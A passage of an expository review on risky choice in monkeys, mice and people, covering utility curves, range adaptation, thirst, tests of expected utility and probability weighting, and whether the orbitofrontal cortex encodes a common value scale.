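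A gamble that yields either 0.35 or 0.5 ml is near the top of a range from 0 to 0.5 ml but in the lower half of a range from 0 to 1 ml. If a monkey's utility curve is fixed, the monkey should treat this gamble the same way in weeks with the smaller range and weeks with the larger one. If the whole curve shrinks to fit the smaller range, the monkey may avoid the gamble in those weeks and seek it in the weeks with the larger range.

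Bujold and colleagues compared areas under the curves to score where each monkey fell between these possibilities. A score of 0 means the curve for a narrow range is a piece of the full-range curve, and a score of 1 means it is the whole full-range curve rescaled to fit the narrow range.

| Monkey | Narrow range | Adaptation score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.5 ml | 0.51 |
| A | 0.5 to 1 ml | 0.21 |
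| B | 0 to 0.5 ml | 1.14 |
| B | 0.5 to 1 ml | 0.69 |
| C | 0 to 0.5 ml | 0.98 |

The time each monkey had to adjust to a new range of rewards may explain some of the differences. Monkey C's score was close to 1, but that monkey had received only small rewards for 54 weeks before the second set of measurements. Monkey A had 17 days of large rewards after a month on the full range, and still chose much as if small rewards were available. In monkeys A and B, the point at which the curve changed from convex to concave lagged behind each change of range.

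Slow adaptation could reconcile these results with the earlier checks. Stauffer's monkey B showed no concave part between 0 and 0.5 ml, but if that test came soon after testing over the full range, the curve may not have had time to shift. The two curves that Genest and colleagues joined resemble monkey A's low score for large rewards.

The scores for monkey B are less certain than the others. The experimenters checked the curves with separate gambles, which confirmed the switch from seeking risk to avoiding it in every case except monkey B's full range. They calculated both of monkey B's scores against that full-range curve. But the general result doesn't depend on monkey B, and it means that an amount such as 0.8 ml isn't a fixed threshold at which a monkey becomes cautious.

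### Thirst as a form of poverty

Economists usually expect richer people to be more willing to risk a given sum. Yamada, Tymula and colleagues (2013), in *Thirst-dependent Risk Preferences in Monkeys Identify a Primitive Form of Wealth*, tested whether the same is true of monkeys and water. They treated the water in a monkey's body as its wealth and estimated it from blood osmolality, the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood, which rises as the body loses water. The monkeys took more risks when they were better hydrated.

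A simple utility function behaves in this way. Suppose a monkey's utility is the logarithm of all the water it has, including what it is about to drink, and it faces a 50/50 gamble on 0 or 2 units. If it already has 1 unit, the gamble is worth as much to it as a certain √(1 × 3) − 1, or about 0.73 units. If it has 10, the gamble is worth √(10 × 12) − 10, or about 0.95 units. The monkey therefore values the gamble closer to its average payoff of 1 unit when it has more water.

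In *Trait and State-Dependent Risk Attitude of Monkeys*, Fujimoto and Minamimoto (2019) similarly found that three monkeys releasing a lever to earn juice became more willing to take risks as they accumulated it. But not every experiment has found an effect of thirst. The review *Nonhuman gamblers* (2014) describes an experiment by McCoy and Platt in which macaques strongly preferred a risky target whatever their internal state. They still preferred it when the chance of the larger reward fell from 50% to 30%, so gambling earned them less juice.

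People's attitude to risk may change in the opposite direction when they are hungry and thirsty. Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, tested 55 people twice, once after a full lunch and once after four hours without food or drink. They chose between small sure amounts and gambles on larger amounts of money, snacks or water. They then received the results of a few randomly chosen trials and stayed in the laboratory for two hours with nothing else to eat or drink, so they had a reason to take the choices about snacks and water seriously.

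The participants were slightly less cautious on average when deprived, with their mean exponent rising from 0.63 to 0.70, where 1 would be risk-neutral. But people who had been very cautious after lunch became bolder, while those who had enjoyed gambling became more cautious. Levy and colleagues also found that attitudes varied less between people in the deprived session, for all three kinds of reward. If extreme scores on the first test were partly luck, that could explain why those people moved toward the average, but not why the group as a whole became more alike.

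### Gambling to survive the night

Yamada's result is the opposite of a well-known prediction in foraging theory. The energy-budget rule, which the biologists Thomas Caraco and David Stephens developed around 1980, says that an animal should avoid risk when it expects to find enough food to survive and seek risk when it doesn't.

Imagine a small bird that needs 10 more seeds before dark to survive the night. One patch of ground always yields 8 seeds, while another yields 4 or 12 with equal probability. Both average 8, but the bird will starve if it chooses the first patch and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the second. If the bird needs only 6 seeds, the first patch guarantees survival and the second gives it an even chance.

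The rule also works when intake can take many values. Suppose the amount of food follows a bell curve with average μ and spread (standard deviation) σ, and the bird needs an amount R. The chance of starving falls as (μ − R)/σ rises. If μ is greater than R, the bird can raise this ratio by choosing a smaller spread. If μ is less than R, the ratio is negative, and a larger spread raises it toward zero.

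The bird in this example cares only about surviving, so its utility is 0 for fewer than 10 seeds and 1 for 10 or more. It has no taste for risk as such. Whether it gambles depends on how its options compare with this threshold, which changes with how much it has already eaten.

The evidence for the rule is mixed. In its report on the experiment with thirsty monkeys, Salon (2013) cites a contrasting earlier finding that birds take more risks when hungry. Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011), in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, found the opposite in mice. The mice chose between a lever that gave a small sure reward and one that gave a larger uncertain reward with the same average payoff. They were indifferent to risk when well fed but avoided it when they were deprived of food or water and working for sugar solution. The researchers concluded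 that their results falsify the rule.

That conclusion is right if the rule is that hungry animals gamble. But in the bird example, hunger matters only because a small sure meal would leave the bird short of what it needs to survive. A hungry laboratory mouse may not face any such threshold, particularly if it can expect food later. De Petrillo and Rosati similarly point out that missing a meal rarely threatens a larger animal's life, and that such animals may seek risk more often when they have plenty of energy. The rule might therefore hold for small birds in winter but be little help in predicting how a monkey chooses between sips of juice.

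### Does utility attach to each reward or to the total?

A monkey that cared only about its total water or juice should be nearly neutral about small gambles. Rabin showed how strong this constraint is, using bets for money. A person who judges bets by total wealth and always refuses a 50/50 bet to lose $100 or win $110 must also refuse a 50/50 bet with a much larger possible loss, however large the prize.

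To see why, assume that the person's utility depends on total wealth and that extra money never becomes more valuable as wealth rises. If the person's last 100 dollars are worth an average of 1 unit of utility each, losing them lowers utility by 100 units. Because the person refuses the bet, winning $110 can add at most 100 units, so each of those dollars is worth at most 10/11 of a unit on average.

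The person would also refuse the bet after becoming $110 richer, so the next $110 can add at most 10/11 of 100, or about 91. The $110 after that can add at most about 83, and so on. Even an infinite series of such gains adds up to no more than

100 / (1 − 10/11) = 1,100.

Each further loss reduces utility by a larger amount. The first $110 lost reduces it by at least 110 units, the next $110 by at least 121, and the next by at least 133. After eight such losses, the person has lost $880 and more than 1,250 units of utility. No prize could add that much, so the person must refuse any bet with an even chance of losing $880. Few people are that cautious, so those who refuse the small bet are probably not judging it by its effect on their total wealth.

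We can show this even more directly in monkeys, using measurements by Stauffer and colleagues. Suppose monkey A has drunk 100 ml and faces the gamble on 0.9 or 1.2 ml. It will finish with a total of 100.9 or 101.2 ml. It would finish with the same totals if it had drunk 100.8 ml and faced the gamble on 0.1 or 0.4 ml. Monkey A valued the small gamble at 0.34 ml, so if only the total mattered, it should value the large one at 0.8 + 0.34 = 1.14 ml, but it valued it at 0.92 ml. The amount the monkeys had already drunk that day did not significantly affect their choices, so a change in thirst doesn't explain the gap.

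A monkey that values rewards this way can get less juice over a long session. Monkey A should prefer a sure 0.95 ml to the large gamble, because it values the gamble at 0.92 ml. Over 100 choices, the sure reward would give it 95 ml, while the gamble would give it 105 ml on average and almost certainly more than 100 ml.

Yamada's finding that the monkeys' total water affected their choices doesn't show that only the total matters, because thirst can also change how a monkey values each drink. A utility function could take both the size of the drink and the monkey's state as inputs, and it would need to anyway to describe how monkeys' preferences between juices change as they drink. Comparing body water to wealth is helpful, but the logarithmic example above goes further than the evidence because it assumes that a monkey cares only about the total.

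### A test that joins risk to the common scale

If a monkey assigns utility to each reward, it might have one utility curve for all goods or a separate curve for each. An experimenter could find out which by combining the monkey's exchange rates between goods with its choices between gambles.

Suppose 1 ml of grape juice is worth 3 ml of apple juice at all amounts, and a monkey finds a 50/50 gamble on 0.9 or 1.2 ml of grape as good as a sure 1.0 ml. Since 0.9 ml of grape is worth 2.7 ml of apple and 1.2 ml is worth 3.6 ml, a 50/50 gamble on 2.7 or 3.6 ml of apple should be as good as the grape gamble. The apple gamble should therefore be worth 1.0 ml of grape, or 3.0 ml of apple. If the monkey valued it at its average payoff of 3.15 ml instead, no single utility function could describe its choices.

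Comparing attitudes to risk at equal volumes of grape and apple juice would be misleading. Suppose the monkey's utility curve for grape juice is convex up to 0.8 ml and concave above that. A gamble between 0.9 and 1.2 ml of grape falls on the concave part, but the same volumes of apple are worth only 0.3 and 0.4 ml of grape, on the convex part. A monkey with one common scale should therefore avoid the grape gamble and seek the apple gamble, so different attitudes to equal volumes can be evidence for a common scale.

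The experimenter would also have to use the same kind of task for both gambles, test them at similar levels of thirst, and first give the monkey time to get used to equivalent ranges of the two juices. Otherwise a failure could be due to one of the effects of task, state or range described above.

No study appears to have run this test in animals. Lak and colleagues came close by offering monkeys safe and risky amounts of two juices, but they used the same gamble for both juices and didn't adjust the amounts for the exchange rate. Monkey A was indifferent to the risk, which fits a common scale, because a straight utility curve for one juice stays straight when converted to the other. Monkey B liked the risk, so testing its choices properly would have required rescaling the amounts.

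Experiments with people have compared attitudes to risk across a wider range of goods. Rosati and Hare (2016), in *Reward currency modulates human risk preferences*, divided 75 people into three groups that made 12 choices each, one group about food, one about small prizes and one about money. People in the food group first ranked five snacks. The safe option was their middle-ranked snack, and the risky option gave them their favourite or least favourite with equal probability. The prizes ranged from a paperclip to a notebook and were worth about as much as the money. People took more risks with food and with prizes than with money.

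The result for prizes suggests that food isn't a special case. People may value a dollar differently from a snack or a pen because they can spend it on many things. A second experiment supports this explanation, since people were more willing to gamble with money when the experimenters restricted its use than when they could exchange it freely.

But Rosati and Hare's results don't show whether people have a common scale. Each group saw only one kind of reward, so the results give no exchange rates between different kinds. A ranking of snacks also doesn't show how much more someone likes one than another. If someone likes pretzels only a little more than Cheerios but loves M&M's, an even chance of M&M's or Cheerios is better for them than sure pretzels, so they could choose the gamble without liking risk.

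The experiment by Levy and colleagues comes closer, because the same people gambled for money, food and water and also chose between goods. The researchers had already found that people's attitudes to risk were highly correlated across these rewards. After lunch, the group's exponents were 0.59 for money, 0.50 for food and 0.45 for water.

With curves of this form, a constant exchange rate requires equal exponents, because converting one good into another at a fixed rate multiplies every amount by the same number, which leaves the exponent unchanged. Unequal exponents are compatible with a common scale if the exchange rate changes with the amount. If the exponents for money and food are accurate, doubling an amount of food should multiply its value in money by 2^(0.50/0.59), or about 1.8. Levy and colleagues could not check this, because their choices between goods always offered a sure $0.50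 or a gamble on food or water. They would also have needed to offer choices between sure amounts of food and varying sums of money.

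## Do animals obey expected utility theory when outcomes are uncertain?

A curve fitted to a monkey's choices between gambles measures utility only if those choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. For example, the bisection method assigns a utility of 0.5 to the monkey's certainty equivalent for a 50/50 gamble between the best and worst amounts, but that value may be wrong if the monkey's choices violate the independence axiom.

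### How misjudged odds can look like a curved utility function

Suppose a monkey values juice in exact proportion to its volume, but treats a 50% chance of the better outcome as if it were 60%. It will value a 50/50 gamble between 0 and 1 ml as much as a certain 0.6 ml. An experimenter who assumes that the monkey treats 50% as 50% will then assign 0.6 ml a utility of 0.5, and will repeat the error in two more steps of bisection.

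| Gamble | Certainty equivalent | Utility the experimenter assigns | Monkey's actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 ml | 0.60 ml | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0 or 0.60 ml | 0.36 ml | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 or 1 ml | 0.84 ml | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The experimenter's curve rises by about 0.7 per millilitre at the bottom and 1.6 at the top, so it looks convex even though the monkey's utility is a straight line.

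More 50/50 gambles could reveal the mistake, but it would be easy to miss. The experimenter's curve predicts that a gamble on 0.36 or 0.84 ml is worth 0.60 ml to the monkey, which actually values it at about 0.65 ml, and noisy choices can hide a gap of 0.05 ml. The curves that Stauffer and colleagues measured did predict the values of 12 new gambles, but those gambles were also 50/50, so this is weak evidence that the monkeys judged the odds correctly. Distorted odds alone can't explain why those monkeys switched from seeking risk to avoiding it, but they could change the reward size at which the switch seems to happen. Experimenters need to vary the probabilities to separate utility from distorted probabilities.

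### Trading probability against amount

Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021) examined whether four macaques satisfied the continuity axiom in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*. In one test, a monkey chose between a sure 0.25 ml of juice and a gamble that paid 0.5 ml or nothing, with the chance of winning varying from trial to trial. The monkey satisfied continuity if it preferred the sure juice at some probability and the gamble at another, and chose the gamble more often as the chance of winning rose. A monkey that always chose the option with the largest possible prize would fail because it would take the gamble at every probability.

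All four monkeys passed with every set of rewards. The chance of winning at which they were indifferent between the gamble and the sure amount rose, as it should, when the experimenters increased the sure amount to 0.35 ml or cut the prize to 0.4 ml. Two of the monkeys also passed when both options were gambles, some with three possible outcomes.

This was an easy test to pass, because there was little reason to expect a monkey to treat one sip of juice as infinitely better than another. But the results show that the monkeys traded probability against amount rather than looking at only one of them. A monkey could make such trades smoothly while still treating a 50% chance as if it were 60%, so the results don't show whether the monkeys satisfy the independence axiom.

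### Two tests of independence

In 1985, the economists Battalio, Kagel and MacDonald began publishing experiments with rodents. The rodents violated independence in ways broadly similar to people. In 2022, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues ran the first such tests in monkeys. Three macaques chose between gambles on 0, 0.25 and 0.5 ml of juice or water. Each monkey faced 18 common-consequence tests and 18 common-ratio tests, repeated many times.

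In a common-consequence test, experimenters change both options in the same way and check whether the animal still prefers the same one. The following options would make one such test.

| Option | Chance of nothing | Chance of 0.25 ml | Chance of 0.5 ml |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| D | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The monkey chooses between A and B, and separately between C and D. Replacing a 60% chance of 0.25 ml with a 60% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. Let nothing have a utility of 0, 0.5 ml a utility of 1, and 0.25 ml a utility of u. A's expected utility exceeds B's by u − (0.6u + 0.2), or 0.4u − 0.2, and C's exceeds D's by the same amount. If the frequency of a monkey's choices depends only on the difference in expected utility, it should choose A over B as often as it chooses C over D, and any reliable difference between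 those frequencies violates expected utility theory.

A common-ratio test multiplies the chances of winning in both options by the same number. Suppose A is again a sure 0.25 ml, while B is a 60% chance of 0.5 ml. Halving the chances gives C, a 50% chance of 0.25 ml, and D, a 30% chance of 0.5 ml. The difference in expected utility is u − 0.6 for the first pair and half that for the second. An animal that prefers B to A should therefore also prefer D to C, but if its choices are noisy, it should choose the preferred option less often in the second pair. Under the usual model of noisy choice, a monkey that takes B 80% of the time should take D only 67% of the time. Expected utility theory therefore allows the preference to weaken in this test, but not to reverse.

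The monkeys' preferences clearly reversed between the first pair of options and the second in only 9 of 108 tests (8%), and one monkey produced 8 of the 9. Smaller changes were much more common. How often the monkeys chose each option changed significantly in 28 of the 54 common-ratio tests, though noise could explain some of these changes. It also changed significantly in 22 of the 54 common-consequence tests, where chance alone should have produced about three such results.

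The largest average changes in common-consequence tests were about 51, 33 and 25 percentage points in the three monkeys. These figures are double the researchers' index of change, which is half the difference between how often a monkey chose A and how often it chose C. All three changes went in the opposite direction to the one Allais described, as did 17 of the 22 significant changes. People who follow Allais's pattern give up the safer option once it is no longer certain, but these monkeys usually chose it more often.

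### What weighting the probabilities adds

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, explains such patterns with a weighting function w that turns each probability into a decision weight. In its later, cumulative version, a gamble on the three amounts of juice has the value

V = u × w(chance of at least 0.25 ml) + (1 − u) × w(chance of 0.5 ml).

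If w leaves every probability unchanged, V is the expected utility. In the common-consequence example, choosing A over B raises the chance of getting at least 0.25 ml from 80% to 100%, while choosing C over D raises it from 20% to 40%. In both cases the monkey gives up the same 20% chance of the larger prize. Expected utility theory treats the two increases as equal. On the weighting curve Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues fitted to monkey C, the first increase adds about 0.09 to the decision weight and the second about 0.28. The safer option therefore gains about three times as much in the second choice, and most of the monkeys' preferences shifted in that direction.

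The researchers compared three models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Monkey A | Monkey B | Monkey C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 204.4 | 144.8 | 216.8 |
| Expected utility | 149.5 | 118.7 | 115.6 |
| Utility with weighted probabilities | 140.5 | 114.4 | 110.4 |

The model with probability weighting fitted best in all three monkeys, but between 86% and 95% of the improvement over a model based on average payoffs came from adding a utility curve. Weighting matters more in the common-consequence tests, where expected utility predicts no change. Even in those tests, the weighting model's predictions for each session correlated with the observed changes at only 0.46, 0.21 and 0.29 in the three monkeys. Noise in single sessions must explain part of the mismatch, but the weighting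 model is still far from complete. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues acknowledge that other theories of how noise affects choices might explain some violations without any weighting.

### Weights that change with the task

Monkeys don't seem to weight probabilities by a fixed curve, which would be easy to add to a utility function. In *Probability Distortion Depends on Choice Sequence in Rhesus Monkeys*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and Schultz (2019) offered two monkeys choices between sure amounts of juice and gambles that gave either 0.5 ml or nothing. When gambles with different odds came in random order, the monkeys overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones. When the same gamble was repeated trial after trial, they did the opposite. The pictures and rewards were identical, so the order alone changed how much sure juice a monkey would give up for a 10% or an 80% chance. Recent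 outcomes seem to have contributed to the difference, because they affected the monkeys' next choices.

Presenting gambles in random order does not always produce the same curve either. The 2022 tests of independence also mixed their gambles, yet the fitted curves resembled those from the repeated gambles. In *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses*, monkeys distorted probabilities moderately for gains but strongly for losses.

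Working in a different laboratory, Imaizumi, Tymula and colleagues (2022) found evidence of probability weighting in *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry*. Two monkeys made more than 64,000 choices between gambles that offered 0.1 to 1 ml of liquid with chances from 10% to 100%. A model with probability weighting again beat expected utility. Both monkeys had concave fitted utility curves and treated a 50% chance as roughly 70%.

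Imaizumi and colleagues describe the monkeys as risk-averse because their utility curves are concave. Concavity normally implies risk aversion, but that conclusion doesn't follow with these probability weights. One monkey's utility for x ml was x^0.80, and its weight for a 50% chance was about 0.71. For that monkey, a 50% chance of 1 ml is worth 0.71^(1/0.80), or about 0.66 ml. This is well above the average payoff of 0.5 ml, so the monkey would seek risk in this gamble. The same gamble is worth about 0.48 ml to the other monkey, which makes it close to risk-neutral.

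### Monkeys and people on the same test

Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues compared their monkeys' violations with those in 39 human experiments and correctly predicted the direction of the human changes 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 67% of the time. The human experiments used different gambles, so the researchers had to estimate how the monkeys would have chosen between them.

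Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, avoided this problem by giving both species tests of the same design. Two monkeys chose between gambles on 0, 0.25 and 0.5 ml of water. Online, 126 people chose between gambles on $0, $10 and $20 and were paid for one randomly selected choice. In each test, the experimenters mixed both options with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of nothing and checked whether the preference changed.

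A statistical model fitted to people's choices predicted the monkeys' choices well, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.83. Much of this agreement could arise because both species took the riskier option more often when it had a better chance of the top prize. A model fitted to people's violations, however, failed to predict the monkeys' violations, with a correlation of 0.08. This result is hard to reconcile with the 82% from the indirect comparison, and the direct test is more trustworthy.

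Seak and colleagues traced the difference to utility curves, which were more concave in people than in monkeys. The parameter that sets the shape of the weighting curve did not differ significantly between the species. The researchers suggest that people and monkeys weight probabilities through a common mechanism, and that their violations differ because their utility curves do. That is possible, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence of similarity, especially as each person faced each choice only once. Species may not explain the difference in utility either, because the monkeys had much more practice and half a millilitre of water is a smaller prize than $20.

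### One curve for gambles and another for sure amounts

If a monkey has a single utility function, the same curve should describe both its gambles and its choices between sure amounts. *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys* (Bujold, Seak and colleagues, 2021) measured a curve for each kind of choice in two monkeys, using up to 0.5 ml of blackcurrant juice.

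The experimenters estimated the utility curve for risky choices by bisection, using 50/50 gambles. For the riskless curve, they offered pairs of sure amounts that differed by only 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06 ml, so that the monkeys sometimes took the smaller one. If the noise in a monkey's choices is constant, it should make fewer of these mistakes where its utility curve is steeper. For example, if it takes the larger amount 90% of the time around 0.15 ml and 75% of the time around 0.4 ml, with the same difference in volume, the odds are nine to one and three to one. Under the standard model, the difference in utility is proportional to the logarithm of the odds, so the curve is twice as steep around 0.15 ml.

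The utility curves from risky choices were S-shaped, convex for small amounts and concave for larger ones, while those from riskless choices were nearly straight. Allowing for weighted probabilities brought the two closer, because overweighting the chance of the better outcome explained some of the monkeys' risk seeking. But the curves still differed significantly in both animals. The riskless curve predicted how reliably a monkey would choose the larger of two sure amounts (correlations of 0.44 and 0.48), but the risky curve did not (correlations of about 0.1).

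This counts against the strongest version of a common scale, on which one cardinal function governs both sure choices and gambles. Only one good was involved, so differences between goods can't explain the failure. However, inferring utility from mistakes between sure amounts requires assuming that noise is constant, which isn't part of expected utility theory. The mistakes may instead reflect how well a monkey can tell apart two bars of nearly equal height, and Bujold and colleagues themselves compare the riskless task to perceptual discrimination. Also, because the gambles were all 50/50, the split between utility curvature and probability weighting depends heavily on the curve shapes the researchers assumed.

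The weaker versions of a common scale are unaffected, because both curves rise with volume and so rank sure amounts identically. An animal that distorts probabilities could still value gambles on different goods on a common scale. If a monkey distorts a 50% chance in the same way for grape and apple juice, equivalent gambles on the two juices become more or less attractive to the same degree, and the exchange rate between the juices stays the same.

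### Is expected utility close enough?

A defender of expected utility theory could accept all these violations but argue that they are small. In the continuity experiment, a model with an S-shaped utility curve and undistorted probabilities predicted the chance of winning at which each monkey was indifferent, typically with an error of no more than 3 percentage points for one monkey and 5 for another. A model based on average payoffs missed by about 11 and 27 points. Adding probability weights improved the fit only marginally, and it slightly increased the prediction error for the second monkey. Outright reversals were also rare, so expected utility is a reasonable way to predict many of these monkeys' choices.

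The defence is weaker for choices like those in the common-consequence tests, where a model that predicts no change can be wrong by 51 percentage points. These errors are also systematic, so collecting more choices would not average them out. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues suggest that long training may explain why reversals were rare, and it may also have made the violations smaller than they would be in other monkeys. The evidence comes from very few animals, and one macaque, Tigger, took part in the 2022 tests of independence, the comparison with people, and the comparison of risky and riskless choice.

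How closely expected utility theory must approximate behavior also depends on its use. It can predict which gamble a monkey will take as long as its errors in utility and probability roughly cancel. Measuring marginal utility requires separating the effects of utility and probability, so the choice of model can change the result. Bujold and colleagues found that their monkeys' utility curves were more convex than concave when they fitted the choices with expected utility, but mostly more concave than convex when they allowed for probability weighting in the same choices.

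## Is the common scale in the brain or only in the description?

An animal can choose as if it maximised value without computing any values. Milton Friedman made this point about people in 1953 by comparing them to a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if working out the geometry but may not know any. Economists mainly want to describe and predict choices, so they can usually leave open how those choices are produced. Neuroscientists who study choice have mostly assumed that the brain computes values and compares them. Hayden and Niv challenged that assumption in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* in 2021, and Sripada defended a version of it in 2026.

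On the as-if reading, a value is a number that an observer assigns to summarise an animal's choices. On the mechanistic reading, something in the brain represents how good each option is on one scale for all kinds of goods, and the animal chooses based on where the options fall on that scale.

Choices alone may not show whether the common scale is in the brain or only in the description. A monkey that had memorised a response to every pair of offers could show a steady exchange rate and a consistent ranking without using a scale. But with ten amounts of each of ten juices, it would have to memorise responses to 4,500 pairs of different juices, whereas with a scale it would need only 100 values. If one juice went bad, it would have to change 900 responses instead of ten values. Sripada calls this the "How else?" argument for a common scale. The argument counts against complete memorisation,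 but a brain might also use simple approximations that involve no scale.

### Brain activity that follows value

Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued for a neural common currency in a 2012 review. *The root of all value* (2014), a blog post about the review, quotes their criterion that activity must be equal when two different rewards are equally desirable. The chosen value cells in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex come close to meeting this criterion for juices, and some dopamine neurons come close for juice and food.

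Brain imaging studies in people have covered a wider range of goods. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, an article critical of the common-currency idea, activity in parts of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, varies with amounts of money, the pleasantness of smells and tastes, the attractiveness of faces and the beauty of scenery. In one experiment, activity at the front of the brain also varied with the rate at which people traded money for views of attractive faces.

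Overlapping activity is weaker evidence than it looks, because each point in a brain scan covers a huge number of neurons, and separate groups for food and money could sit side by side and appear as one. A better test is whether the pattern of activity that distinguishes good food from poor food also distinguishes large sums of money from small ones. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) cites two studies that used such patterns to predict values or preferences across categories.

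But both studies used only rewards, and a better reward also attracts more attention. Including losses would help separate value from attention, because a large loss attracts as much attention as a large gain but has the opposite value.

### Interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex

A correlation does not show that the activity affects choices, so several laboratories have altered the activity directly. Kuwabara and colleagues used light to switch on inhibitory neurons in mice, which silenced the lateral orbital area, the mouse counterpart of the monkey's orbitofrontal cortex. The mice were choosing between water and sugar water, and the light came on in randomly selected trials. In all seven mice, choices became noisier and the exchange rate varied erratically from session to session. The light did not have these effects in three control mice whose neurons could not respond to it.

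The mice needed this area to choose normally. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) note in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that without it, the mice fell back on habits such as licking the same side repeatedly. The mice may have lost the values of the drinks, the ability to compare them, or both. A mouse that had forgotten which smell stood for which drink might also behave this way.

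Electrical stimulation in monkeys gives more specific evidence. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that a low current raised the value of individual offers and biased choices in a predictable direction, while a high current made choices noisier. The bias depended on the range of amounts on offer, as expected if the current added to the firing of offer value cells. Suppose such a cell's firing always rises by 10 spikes a second between the bottom and top of the range in a session. Two extra spikes a second would then add the equivalent of 0.4 units of juice if the range is 0 to 2 units, and 2 units if it is 0 to 10. A general effect on attention or eye movements would not obviously depend on the range in this way.

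The increase in noise was harder to interpret, because a high current can spread to nerve fibres that serve other regions. In the 2022 experiment, Ballesta and colleagues therefore used much weaker currents, of 5 to 15 microamps. Two monkeys saw one offer and then another, so they had to value both but could compare them only once the second appeared. Stimulation during the second offer made choices noisier over 42 sessions without systematically changing the exchange rate. Stimulation during the first offer had no such effect over 49 sessions. The monkeys responded as quickly as usual and made no more errors, so they had probably not lost interest in the task.

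Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex helps to compare values. The timing supports this, but a monkey looking at the second offer also has to remember the first, and the current might have disturbed that memory. The result also doesn't show whether the brain compares values on a scale that covers all goods or in a way more specific to these two juices.

Experiments with rats suggest the opposite. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silencing the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not change rats' choices between food pellets. It did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in a different task, which shows that the method worked. In an earlier experiment, silencing the outer part also left rats' choices unchanged.

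Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, suggest that these rats were so well trained that they no longer needed the area. In their view, the orbitofrontal cortex mainly holds a map of the task, which an animal can use to work out values when it has to. In one experiment, rats smelled odours in two alternating sequences. Their orbitofrontal neurons distinguished the sequences even at points where the odour and the expected reward were identical, so those neurons must carry information other than value.

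In WashU Medicine's announcement of the 2020 stimulation results, Padoa-Schioppa suggested that the same circuit underlies every choice based on subjective preference, even whom to marry. Choices between two juices can't support such a broad claim, and the rats' choices between pellets count against it. Value signals also appear in several other regions, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that interfering with those regions affects choices too. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, points to evidence that when options differ in the physical effort they require, the brain combines costs and benefits in the anterior cingulate cortex instead.

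### Can value be measured apart from choice?

Hayden and Niv define value as an option's worth on a common scale, regardless of what other options are available. They accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, but doubt that it usually does.

Part of their case is that we can't measure value separately from choice. A monkey may choose apple juice because it looked at the apple picture for longer, or because it chose apple last time. We could say that looking longer raised the juice's value, or that it affected the choice without changing the value. But if every influence on choice counts as a change in value, the idea of value is as empty as assuming a change of state whenever choices conflict. Likewise, to show that a neuron tracks value rather than preference, we need a case where the two differ, but preferences are our only measure of value.

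Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, try to avoid this circularity. Two monkeys chose between juices that appeared either together or one after the other, and they favoured the second juice when the two appeared in sequence. The monkeys might have valued a juice more when it came second, or they might have valued it the same but made a biased comparison. Both explanations predict the same choices, but the offer value cells showed no sign of the bias. It appeared only in neurons involved in the comparison, so Shi and colleagues conclude that the monkeys sometimes chose the juice they valued less.

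This separates value from the choices that the experimenters wanted to explain, but not from choice altogether, because they identified the offer value cells by matching neurons' firing to values inferred from choices. A sceptic could describe the same result as an early preference signal followed by a later one.

Sripada responds to the related complaint that the common-currency view is untestable, but he does not propose an independent measure of value. On his account, the view consists of specific hypotheses about how brains learn values, compare options and settle conflicts between decision systems, and it would be false if most of those hypotheses failed.

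### Choosing between unlike goods with simple rules

Hayden and Niv also argue that an animal or person can choose between very different goods without putting them on one scale. For example, someone choosing between two flats could take the cheaper one if the rents differ by more than 100, and otherwise take the larger one.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Floor area |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 50 m² |
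| B | 1,080 | 60 m² |
| C | 1,160 | 70 m² |

This person takes B over A and C over B, because the rents are close, but takes A over C because A is much cheaper. The rule uses rent and space without setting how much rent a square metre is worth. These choices form a cycle, so no fixed set of values for the three flats could reproduce them. Hayden and Niv report that a rule of this kind, called the priority heuristic, can explain several patterns in people's choices between gambles, including the one Allais described.

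Simple rules can also produce signals that look like values. When honeybees choose a nest site, each scout checks only three or four of about 20 relevant features, and not very accurately. Scouts then compete to recruit others to the sites they like. The number of bees supporting a site tends to rise with its quality, although no bee has worked out its overall value. A neuroscientist might mistake a similar signal in a brain for the result of a valuation.

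Sripada concedes that someone following such a rule does not choose directly by the options' values, but replies that value may have determined which rule they used. Suppose careful planning finds the better of two options 90% of the time and habit finds it 70% of the time. If the better option is worth 10 units more, planning gains 2 units on average, so it is worthwhile if the extra time and effort reduce value by less than that. Doubling the difference in value between the options doubles the gain, but if planning is no more accurate than habit, the gain is zero however large the difference.

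People seem to behave this way. Sripada cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman in which larger rewards for accuracy made people plan more, but only in tasks where planning improved accuracy. If people simply thought harder whenever more was at stake, they would also have planned more in the tasks where planning didn't help.

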